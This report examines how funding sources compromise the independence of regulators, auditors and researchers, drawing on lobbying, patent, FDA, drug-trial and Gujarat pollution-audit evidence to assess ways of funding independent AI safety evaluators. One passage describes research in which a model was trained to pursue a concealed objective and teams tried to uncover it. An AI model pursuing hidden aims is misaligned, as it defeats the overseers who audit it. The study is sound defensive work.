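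The researchers mainly compared each pair with itself over time, because simply comparing pairs with and without grants would be misleading. A drug company's foundation tends to support health charities, and both the company and the charities comment on health rules, so they would often comment on the same rules even if the money had no effect. Suppose a bank and a housing charity comment on the same rule in four years out of ten. The pair counts as evidence of an effect if those years come straight after the bank's grants, but adds nothing to the estimated effect if they are unrelated to the grants' timing. This separate baseline for each pair, called a firm-grantee fixed effect, removes every difference between pairs that stays constant over the period, such as a shared industry, home city or political outlook.

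| What the comparison allows for | Extra chance of commenting on the same rule after a grant (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| The year | 1.17 |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit usually is | 0.73 |
| The year, and how often this particular pair comments on the same rule | 0.13 |
| The pair's baseline, and how active each side is in that particular year | 0.08 |

The first figure falls by almost nine-tenths when the researchers compare each pair with itself over time. Most of the raw link between grants and shared comments therefore seems to reflect which nonprofits companies choose to support. But the method may remove too much. If a company funds a nonprofit every year and the money affects the nonprofit's comments every year, the whole effect is counted as part of the pair's baseline.

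On average, a pair commented on the same rule in 0.175% of years, so an extra 0.13 points is a 76% increase. Raymond Fisman, one of the researchers, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the size of the effect relative to the baseline surprised him. But the average covers all possible pairs, nearly all of which have no grant between them. By the study's figures, pairs with a recent grant commented on the same rule in about 1.3% of years, so for them the grant explains an increase of only about a tenth.

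The timing of the grants supports the view that the money had an effect. In the strictest comparison, earlier grants predicted shared comments, but grants made in the year after a comment did not. This counts against the idea that companies reward nonprofits afterwards, and against the idea that relations between them were slowly warming, which would have made later grants predictive as well.

Bertrand and colleagues then compared the texts. Their software turned each comment into a list of numbers describing its vocabulary, with more weight on unusual words, and measured how close the two lists in each pair were. A pair's comments were 6.1% of a standard deviation more alike after a recent grant than at other times, enough to move a typical pair from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of similarity. This shift is small, and the statistical evidence for it is also weaker, meeting only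 a lenient threshold that chance alone would pass one time in ten.

Two comments can use the same words and still disagree, so the researchers measured how negative each comment was. Nonprofits that received grants were neither unusually far from the company in tone nor unusually close to it, so this test offers no positive evidence that the comments agreed more.

Finally, they looked at the discussion that an agency publishes with its final rule. If a company's recent grantee had also commented on the rule, the agency's discussion was more similar to that company's comment than to other companies' comments on the same rule, by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters cited such companies 33% more often. When the researchers included agencies that rarely name anyone, the differences in citations were much smaller, and some were no longer statistically significant.

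Spending on lobbyists did not explain the link between grantees' comments and the agency's discussion. But a company may write a better comment on the rules it cares about most, which are also the rules it gathers allies for. An agency may also discuss a comment at length to reject it. The researchers conclude only that the company seems to get more of the regulator's attention.

### Bought comments or subsidised agreement

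These results could reflect influence, where nonprofits change what they say in return for money ("comments-for-sale"). They could also reflect selection, which the researchers call "comments facilitation", where a company looks for nonprofits that already agree with it about a rule and pays for the staff time they need to say so. Even in that case, the money changes which nonprofits comment.

Individual cases support both. The Florida conference of the NAACP received $225,000 from Florida Power and Light, a utility. In 2014, while the utility was asking state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals, the conference filed comments that repeated the utility's lobbying material word for word. Its director later said it had been clear that the money depended on the conference's support. A homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to support the mobile phone merger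 between AT&T and T-Mobile after receiving a grant from AT&T's foundation. The grant probably did more than help the shelter express an opinion it already had.

A leaked budget document from the Mobil Foundation, by contrast, describes a funder selecting research that already suited it, with no need to ask a scientist to change anything. The document recommended $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda partly because one scientist's findings were already "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and might influence regulation.

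Other cases fit either reading. Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for poor and minority borrowers. The next year, the bank and the institute both objected to a rule that would have made lenders keep part of the risk on many mortgages. The institute's head, Debra Gore-Mann, told Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and that the institute takes similar comments from banks as a sign that it has persuaded them. The text comparison in *Hall of Mirrors* cannot rule this out, because it shows that two comments became more alike but not which side changed.

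Bertrand and colleagues lean towards influence. If selection explained everything, a company would have to identify nonprofits just when they agreed with it more than usual, and fund them then. The increase in similarity also appears, though more weakly, among comparable companies and nonprofits writing to the same agency. The argument is reasonable, but such targeting is more plausible than it sounds because, as the researchers note, large companies employ specialists who watch the agencies every day and call on allies when a rule is coming. A nonprofit's own plans could also produce the pattern. For example, a charity that starts a project on internet access may ask a telecoms company for a grant and comment on telecoms rules in the same year, without either causing the other.

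Grants can mislead a regulator even when they go only to organisations that already agree with the donor. Suppose there are 40 housing charities, of which 30 think a proposed rule would help tenants and 10 think it would harm them. Commenting takes time, so only one in ten does it, and the regulator hears from three supporters and one opponent. A bank that dislikes the rule then gives grants to the 10 opponents, and the money allows five of them to comment. The regulator now hears from five opponents and three supporters. Every comment is sincere, but a regulator that does not know about the grants would conclude that most housing charities oppose the rule, when three-quarters of them support it.

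An official who knew about the grants could take them into account. A law against paying for opinions would stop the Florida arrangement but not the bank in this example. Requiring commenters to disclose recent donors in each comment would help in both cases. Some companies see the value of secrecy. In a 2010 email about funding outside advocates, an executive at the chemical company Monsanto wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

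Companies also have good reason to seek unlikely allies. Chicago Booth describes research by the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz on about 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. The variety of groups supporting a bill was a better predictor of whether a committee would consider it than the number of groups or the money they spent on lobbying. If committees treat variety as a sign of broad support, a company gains more by funding a homeless shelter than by recruiting another company like itself.

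### Charity in the right congressional district

A grant can also be a favour to a politician, who can take credit for money that reaches local voters. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of American corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times what companies give to candidates through political action committees (PACs), the legal channel for corporate campaign contributions.

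The estimate relies on changes in the membership of congressional committees. A company that lobbies mainly about banking has more reason to please a House member once that member joins a committee that oversees banks. The researchers studied 323 corporate foundations between 1998 and 2014. They compared how much each foundation gave to charities in a district while the district's representative sat on relevant committees with how much it gave there at other times. Both charitable gifts and PAC contributions rose when the representative became more relevant to the company.

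In a 2019 version of the paper, Bertrand and colleagues set out how they got from this pattern to a percentage. When the number of the company's issues that a representative's committees covered rose by 1%, PAC contributions rose by 0.636% and charitable gifts by 0.042%. Suppose that all PAC money is political, that a share x of charitable money is political and reacts just as strongly, and that the rest does not react at all. Then

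0.042 = x × 0.636

which makes x about 6.6%, close to the figure they eventually published. The result depends on the assumption that a committee seat makes both kinds of money more useful to the company by the same proportion. If it raised the value of PAC money twice as much, the political share of charity would be 13.2%.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. When a representative left Congress and a less powerful newcomer took the seat, corporate gifts to charities in the district fell and later recovered. Charities with a member of Congress on the board were more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as other charities of similar size in the same state and line of work. The second result is weaker evidence because politicians may join the boards of charities that are already good at raising money.

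The study provides good evidence that some corporate charity follows political power, but it measures the donor's motive, not what the donor got in return, and it does not show that any representative voted differently. If the estimate is right, more than nine-tenths of corporate giving is done for other reasons, so a corporate grant alone is poor evidence of an attempt to buy influence.

### Former staff and future employers

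Money can also reach officials as a salary after they leave government. Between 1998 and 2008, former federal employees brought in 56% of the revenue of American lobbying firms. Clients may have paid for their understanding of policy or for their connections to people in power.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the value of connections from that of ability and experience by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses that connection to the Senate but is just as able and experienced as before. These lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% relative to lobbyists whose former bosses stayed. For a typical former staff member, the lobbyist's team lost about $182,000 a year in business, not all of it salary.

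Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator did not lose revenue before the senator left office, so their business had not already been failing. Their revenue dropped within six months of the senator's departure and was still about 20% lower three years later. It fell by 36% if the senator had served on the Finance Committee and by 31% if the senator had served on the Appropriations Committee, but did not clearly fall if the senator had served on neither. Lobbyists who had worked for members of the House showed no clear loss on average, although those whose former boss sat on its tax-writing committee lost about as much as former staff of senators on the Finance Committee.

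Only 88 lobbyists in the sample lost a connection to a senator, so the figures for individual committees rest on few people. The study is still strong evidence that clients pay for access to particular politicians, but the revenue data do not show whether clients get better laws for their money. Lobbyists may also sell knowledge of what a particular senator thinks, which loses its value at the same time as a friendship with that senator.

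*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018, revised 2024) directly examines decisions that officials made while still in office, using more than a million American patent applications. Patent examiners decide whether to grant each application, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot easily favour a firm by picking out its best ones.

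Patent examiners who later joined a law firm granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others. They might have done so because they wanted a job there. But the firm might also have hired examiners who happened to like its work, in which case their leniency would have led to the job offer.

To distinguish these explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. Examiners who want to work in a particular city would be expected to favour several firms there, and they did grant between 6.2% and 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode area as their later employer. Those who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring. Patents that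 examiners granted to their future employers later received between 21% and 27% fewer citations from other inventors, which suggests that some of those patents should not have been granted.

Together, these checks make examiners' desire for future jobs the most plausible explanation. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that no explicit bargain is needed, since an examiner may avoid annoying a firm that could one day offer a job. They do not recommend banning examiners from taking such jobs, because the prospect of a law-firm salary may attract able people to the patent office and make them work harder.

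Studies of other agencies have reached different results. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of American bank examiners that found no sign of capture. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission tended to hire its tougher lawyers, which would give ambitious officials a reason to be strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the revolving door is more desirable at some agencies than at others. This may depend on what the next employer can observe and values. A law firm that files patent applications learns the name of the examiner on each one, and a friendly examiner saves it work, whereas a firm that defends companies in court needs lawyers who can win cases.

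Staff at an AI evaluator who might later work for an AI company could have an incentive to be lenient or to be thorough. A company that wants to avoid criticism may prefer testers who have caused it no trouble, while one that wants to find its model's faults before anyone else does has reason to hire the tester who found the most. To learn which incentive was stronger, researchers would have to compare what testers wrote about their future employers with what they wrote about other companies, rather than just count how many testers joined AI companies.

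### Drug regulators and the fees that companies pay

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced the fees after years of complaints about slow approvals, and they now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's drug programme. However, no single company can use its fee to buy an approval, because it pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug and cannot take its application to another American regulator.

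The industry as a whole has more leverage. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do with the money. From the beginning, the agency promised to meet deadlines. In the early years, it promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of the more urgent ones within six.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But approval times were already falling before the fees, and the fees let the FDA hire many more reviewers. Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found in 2003 that the speed of review depended mainly on how many staff the agency had, and much less on whether fees or taxes paid for them, so tax funding could probably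 have achieved much of the same speed.

The evidence on safety is less clear. According to the same official report, safety problems led the FDA or the manufacturer to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, this difference could easily be due to chance. Ernst Berndt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2005. In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues counted serious new warnings as well as withdrawals and followed drugs for up to 16 years. They found problems with 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. This difference is more worrying, but the FDA may also have become quicker to issue warnings, particularly after 2004, when the maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it because it caused heart attacks.

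Comparing drugs approved under the same law avoids some of these problems. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were several times more likely to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff found errors in the data, and the researchers corrected them but defended their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the bunched approvals led to more safety problems.

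One objection is that reviewers may take until the deadline over the most difficult drugs, which might have been riskier anyway. If the result is right, though, the deadlines caused the harm, not the payments. The FDA could then reduce the harm by relaxing the deadlines, even if it kept the fees, but switching to tax funding would not help if the deadlines stayed.

The public may still have gained overall, even if safety suffered. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the worst-case loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at about 56,000 years, although this leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale. On these figures, the fees served both the industry and the public. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture at most, and perhaps not capture.

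The FDA's experience is only partly reassuring about private evaluators that AI companies pay. An AI company that dislikes a tester's report can usually hire a different tester next time, so the tester has more to fear than the FDA does. The drug studies could not test what happens when the payer also picks the inspector, but an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

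### Who pays for a drug trial

Research on sponsored medicine is older and much larger than research on comments or patents. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

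Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

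The usual flaws in method did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and reporting all planned outcomes, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But a funder can still make a favourable result more likely when designing the trial, by comparing its drug with a weak treatment or choosing a measure on which the drug is likely to do well. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard checklists for judging trials do not detect.

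Companies pay for large trials of the drugs they think will succeed, so sponsored trials should have better results than average even if everyone is honest. But this selection makes it hard to explain why, in the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Testing a better drug would improve the results, but it would not make authors misdescribe them.

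Stephan Heres and colleagues examined company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other, and reported in 2006 that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. The same two drugs could therefore each beat the other, depending on who had paid for the trial. Differences in quality between the drugs cannot explain such reversals, so something about the design, reporting or publication of the trials must have favoured the sponsor.

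This still does not mean that sponsors changed researchers' minds. Holman and Bruner's simulation shows that a company can get the same result by funding researchers whose honest methods happen to suit its product. Whether the bias came from influence or selection makes little difference to a patient, but it matters a great deal to a reformer, because a rule that protects researchers from pressure would still let sponsors choose whom to fund.

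### Industry money in AI research

Large studies now count industry funding in AI research, but they measure different things from the medical reviews. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements.

Industry funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those that named no funder. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work, and they cited other industry-funded papers somewhat more often than papers with other funding did.

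Gnewuch and Ruas say the trends raise questions about companies' potential control over research topics. That is possible, but there are other explanations for the citations. Companies can choose the strongest applicants, their money buys computing power for more ambitious experiments, and they support subjects that many other people write about. Researchers in a fast-moving subject will also cite recent work, and one another, whoever pays them.

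Acknowledgements miss part of the industry's role as well. A paper by a company's own employees may thank no outside funder, and would then count as unfunded although the company paid for all of it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) took a broader view of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers. It recommends caution because of what other disciplines have found about the consequences of such conflicts, though it does not treat a conflict as a problem in itself.

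Neither study compares the conclusions of industry-funded and independent researchers. A count of conflicts shows how many papers could be biased, and a citation count shows which papers other researchers notice. An AI equivalent of the Cochrane review would need many studies of the same question, such as whether a certain safeguard stops a model from giving dangerous advice, and would compare their answers by funder. It would have the same problem as the drug trials, because a company may submit its safest models for outside testing. The most informative comparisons would be between company-funded and independent tests of the same version of a model.

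## Experiments on auditors, advisers and donors

Experiments can rule out selection because researchers randomly assign who pays whom, or who learns about a payment. The main experimental evidence for pooled payment comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to commission yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

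The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the system produced unreliable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator barely looked at the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in collaboration with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 of these plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

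- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

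Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, suggest that auditors had often made up their figures.

| Share of particulate readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
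| Colleges' rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within legal limits, while the rechecks found that 56% were, so about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this figure by 80%, to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the rechecks found.

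About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the project, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

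The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for readings just above the limit. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

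### Why the same auditors became more truthful

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new system. The difference across all auditors was smaller, at 15 points, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the new system. Neither dishonest character nor higher income can explain why a firm's reports differed, because its character and income were the same whichever plant it was visiting.

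This comparison follows firms rather than individuals, so a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful one to the plants where it expected rechecks. That would also be a response to incentives. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare these firms' reports with the rechecks, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new system received all four. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no fear of a recheck could keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. And an auditor assigned at random but paid less than an audit costs would still have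 to skip measurements.

Some evidence exists on the separate effects of two of the changes, pay for accuracy and rechecks. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately after a recheck at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible. The Gujarat experiment does not prove that pooled payment works by itself, because nobody there tested a pool without rechecks, or one that let plants pick their auditors.

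The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections at the same time. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project, found in a preliminary analysis that raising inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggested that an inspection was still several steps away from punishment.

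### What the regulator kept

The regulator's leadership approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the old one, did not agree to change it until 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which had helped to fund the experiment, reports that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. By 2019 it had still not introduced on-site rechecks, and its own officials examined the reports instead. The brief also reports that two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar audits but made no changes.

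The random assignment of auditors lasted. J-PAL describes software that matches auditors to plants across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose, and plants pay a fixed price. According to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), the regulator still planned to assign auditors by lottery for 2020–21. But without rechecks, the regulator lacks the best way to find out whether auditors still tell the truth.

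In *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report, India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) reviewed audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017–18 and 2018–19. The auditors' air readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports assessed the total quantity of pollutants a plant emitted, and the public could not read any of them. The CAG did not remeasure the pollution, and its sample included refineries and power stations much larger than the plants in the experiment. Its findings raise concerns about the reformed system but cannot show whether false reporting returned.

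India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules. They require random assignment and forbid auditors from having other financial ties to a plant, but leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits assigned by the company itself, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. It quotes Debadityo Sinha, an environmental policy specialist, who warned that the agency supervising the auditors could itself yield to pressure from industry or government.

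### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

A Gujarat auditor who invented a reading presumably knew it was false, but other auditors may believe their own biased reports, and paying them more for accuracy may do little to correct the bias. The psychologist Max Bazerman, with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, described experiments that tested this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). Participants all read the same information about an invented company and estimated its value, some as the buyer's auditor and some as the seller's. They were then asked for a private estimate and told they would earn more if it came close to the judgement of impartial experts. The private estimates from the sellers' auditors were still about 30% higher than those from the buyers' auditors.

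In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that a connection with an interested party affected people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so the researchers inferred that participants believed what they reported.

These experiments were short and used invented clients, so they left out many things that might restrain a professional, such as lawsuits and the opinion of colleagues. Ronald King reported in 2002 that participants who played auditors became too trusting of managers' claims, but that the bias disappeared when they belonged to a group with its own norms. A strong professional culture may help, although the auditors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, belonged to a large and respected profession.

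If bias is unconscious, a rule against changing results for money will not stop it, because nobody thinks they are breaking the rule. It matters more whether auditors come to feel that the company is on their side. Assigning auditors to companies at random, for a limited time, might prevent that feeling from developing. Paying auditors for accuracy, however, can only correct a judgement if somebody later learns the right answer.

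### When disclosure makes advice worse

Reformers often propose that advisers should declare who pays them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with a jar of coins. One participant saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. An adviser who had examined it closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the advisers who profited from high guesses had to disclose this, and the rest did not.

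Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if they kept their interest secret and about $24 if they disclosed it. People who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice, and because they may feel that a warning has given them moral permission. The same three researchers examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

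Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in 2019, and the replication record for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* lists the result as successful. But Sah found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. Their guesses were not clearly higher or less accurate after disclosure, and Sah noted that the original work had not found much effect on them either. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves the people they advise worse off.

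Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Mohin Banker argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Advisers outside the laboratory can refuse a payment that they would be embarrassed to declare, which the jar experiment did not allow. In later experiments that gave advisers this choice, disclosure encouraged them to avoid the conflict of interest.

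Laws that make American drug companies disclose payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research that found a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies responded by paying more money to fewer doctors.

In Gujarat, everybody knew that plants paid their auditors, and the regulator discounted the reports so heavily that it learned almost nothing from them. Similarly, an official who reads that a company paid for a safety test can distrust the result but still does not know what an independent tester would have found.

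### Donors who ask for a meeting

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested what happens when politicians learn that someone gives money. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The request described the members as local campaign donors to a randomly chosen third of the offices, and as local constituents to the rest.

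When the request mentioned donations, 12.5% of offices (eight) made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 2.4% (three) when it did not. The exact ratio is uncertain because the counts are so small, but when the researchers also included other senior officials, donors were still between three and four times as likely to get a meeting.

Selection cannot explain the difference, because the same kind of people were asking in both groups. But the experiment measured access, not votes, and some offices may have expected donors to be better informed or more active in politics. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, congressional staff favoured constituents over contributors when Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva asked them in 2000 to fill an imaginary schedule. Staff may have been reluctant to admit preferring donors, or may have described how they believed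 they behaved.

The same thing could happen in a charity. A director who answers the largest donor's emails first gives that donor more chances to be persuasive. The donor could then influence the charity without ever making a demand that an outsider could find in the record, though Kalla and Broockman's experiment is only indirect evidence for this.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat reform relied on conditions that AI evaluation only partly meets.

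| Gujarat | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Colleges could repeat most measurements within about two weeks, using the same methods | A second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly |
| Dozens of audit firms could do the same work | A few specialised groups do different kinds of work |
| A court order required plants to have audits | Companies largely decide whom to admit, and on what terms |
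| The regulator could close the worst polluters | A government institute may have no power to punish a company |

Some AI results are easy to recheck. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, another team can send the same requests to the same version. A report that a model cannot do something is harder to check, because the first team may not have tried the best methods. A second team can disprove the report by succeeding, but if it also fails, both teams may have missed a method that works.

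Judgements about catastrophic risk are even harder to check. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a company's models cause a catastrophe at 1% a year, and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second, so observers would have very little reason to prefer either evaluator. The company would also have replaced the models many times by then. Nobody could award an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's on such evidence.

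Evaluators can instead be tested on problems with known answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. A fund or regulator could hide faults in some of the models it sends for testing and pay evaluators partly by how many they find and report. This would test whether evaluators can find specific faults and report them honestly, but an evaluator could do well and still be much too optimistic about the overall risk.

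### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million each, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

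An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. It would set standards for assessors and rotate them between companies after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body created by AI companies, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

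A fund like this would stop a company from dismissing an assessor to get a more favourable report. But the companies could still pressure the fund together. If payments are voluntary, they can threaten to leave or contribute less when its standards become too strict. A law requiring AI companies to contribute would reduce this threat, though legislators would have to decide which companies must pay and how much. The fees that drug companies pay the FDA are compulsory, and the industry still negotiates over what the agency does with the money.

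Pooling also replaces several payers with one. On the measure described earlier, an evaluator with five equal corporate clients has a funding concentration of 0.2, while one funded entirely by the pool has a concentration of 1. If the fund's staff preferred one approach to AI safety, evaluators who disagreed would have no other funder. A lottery among qualified assessors would limit the staff's discretion, but it works badly when assessors specialise in different risks, such as deception or biological weapons. Independent money from foundations or governments would help, provided that those funders did not follow the fund's judgements.

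Even with the fund, evaluators would still need access to companies' models. The fund could pay for six months' work on a model, and the company could then refuse to provide it. The fund would therefore need agreements requiring every contributing company to give access to whichever evaluator the fund sends.

### Independence rules without a new way to pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for independent audits of the most advanced AI companies. Payment should never depend on the findings. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else involved should disclose theirs. People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, should have a waiting period first. Auditors should keep audits separate from consulting, and standard contracts should make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient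 auditor. The paper also recommends an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Another of their rules is that no client should supply a large share of an auditor's income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15%. A 10% limit would be awkward for AI because it requires at least ten clients. An auditor with only five leading AI companies among its clients would have to earn at least half its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, but with a limit of 25%, for example, an auditor could lose a quarter of its income by offending one company.

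The other rules could also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Former employees of AI companies often hold shares they cannot easily sell, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors under an independent lead auditor. Because the lead auditor might become a front for the subcontractor, they also propose that lead auditors sign their findings.

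They consider none of this sufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. The alternatives they list include payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well such models work, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

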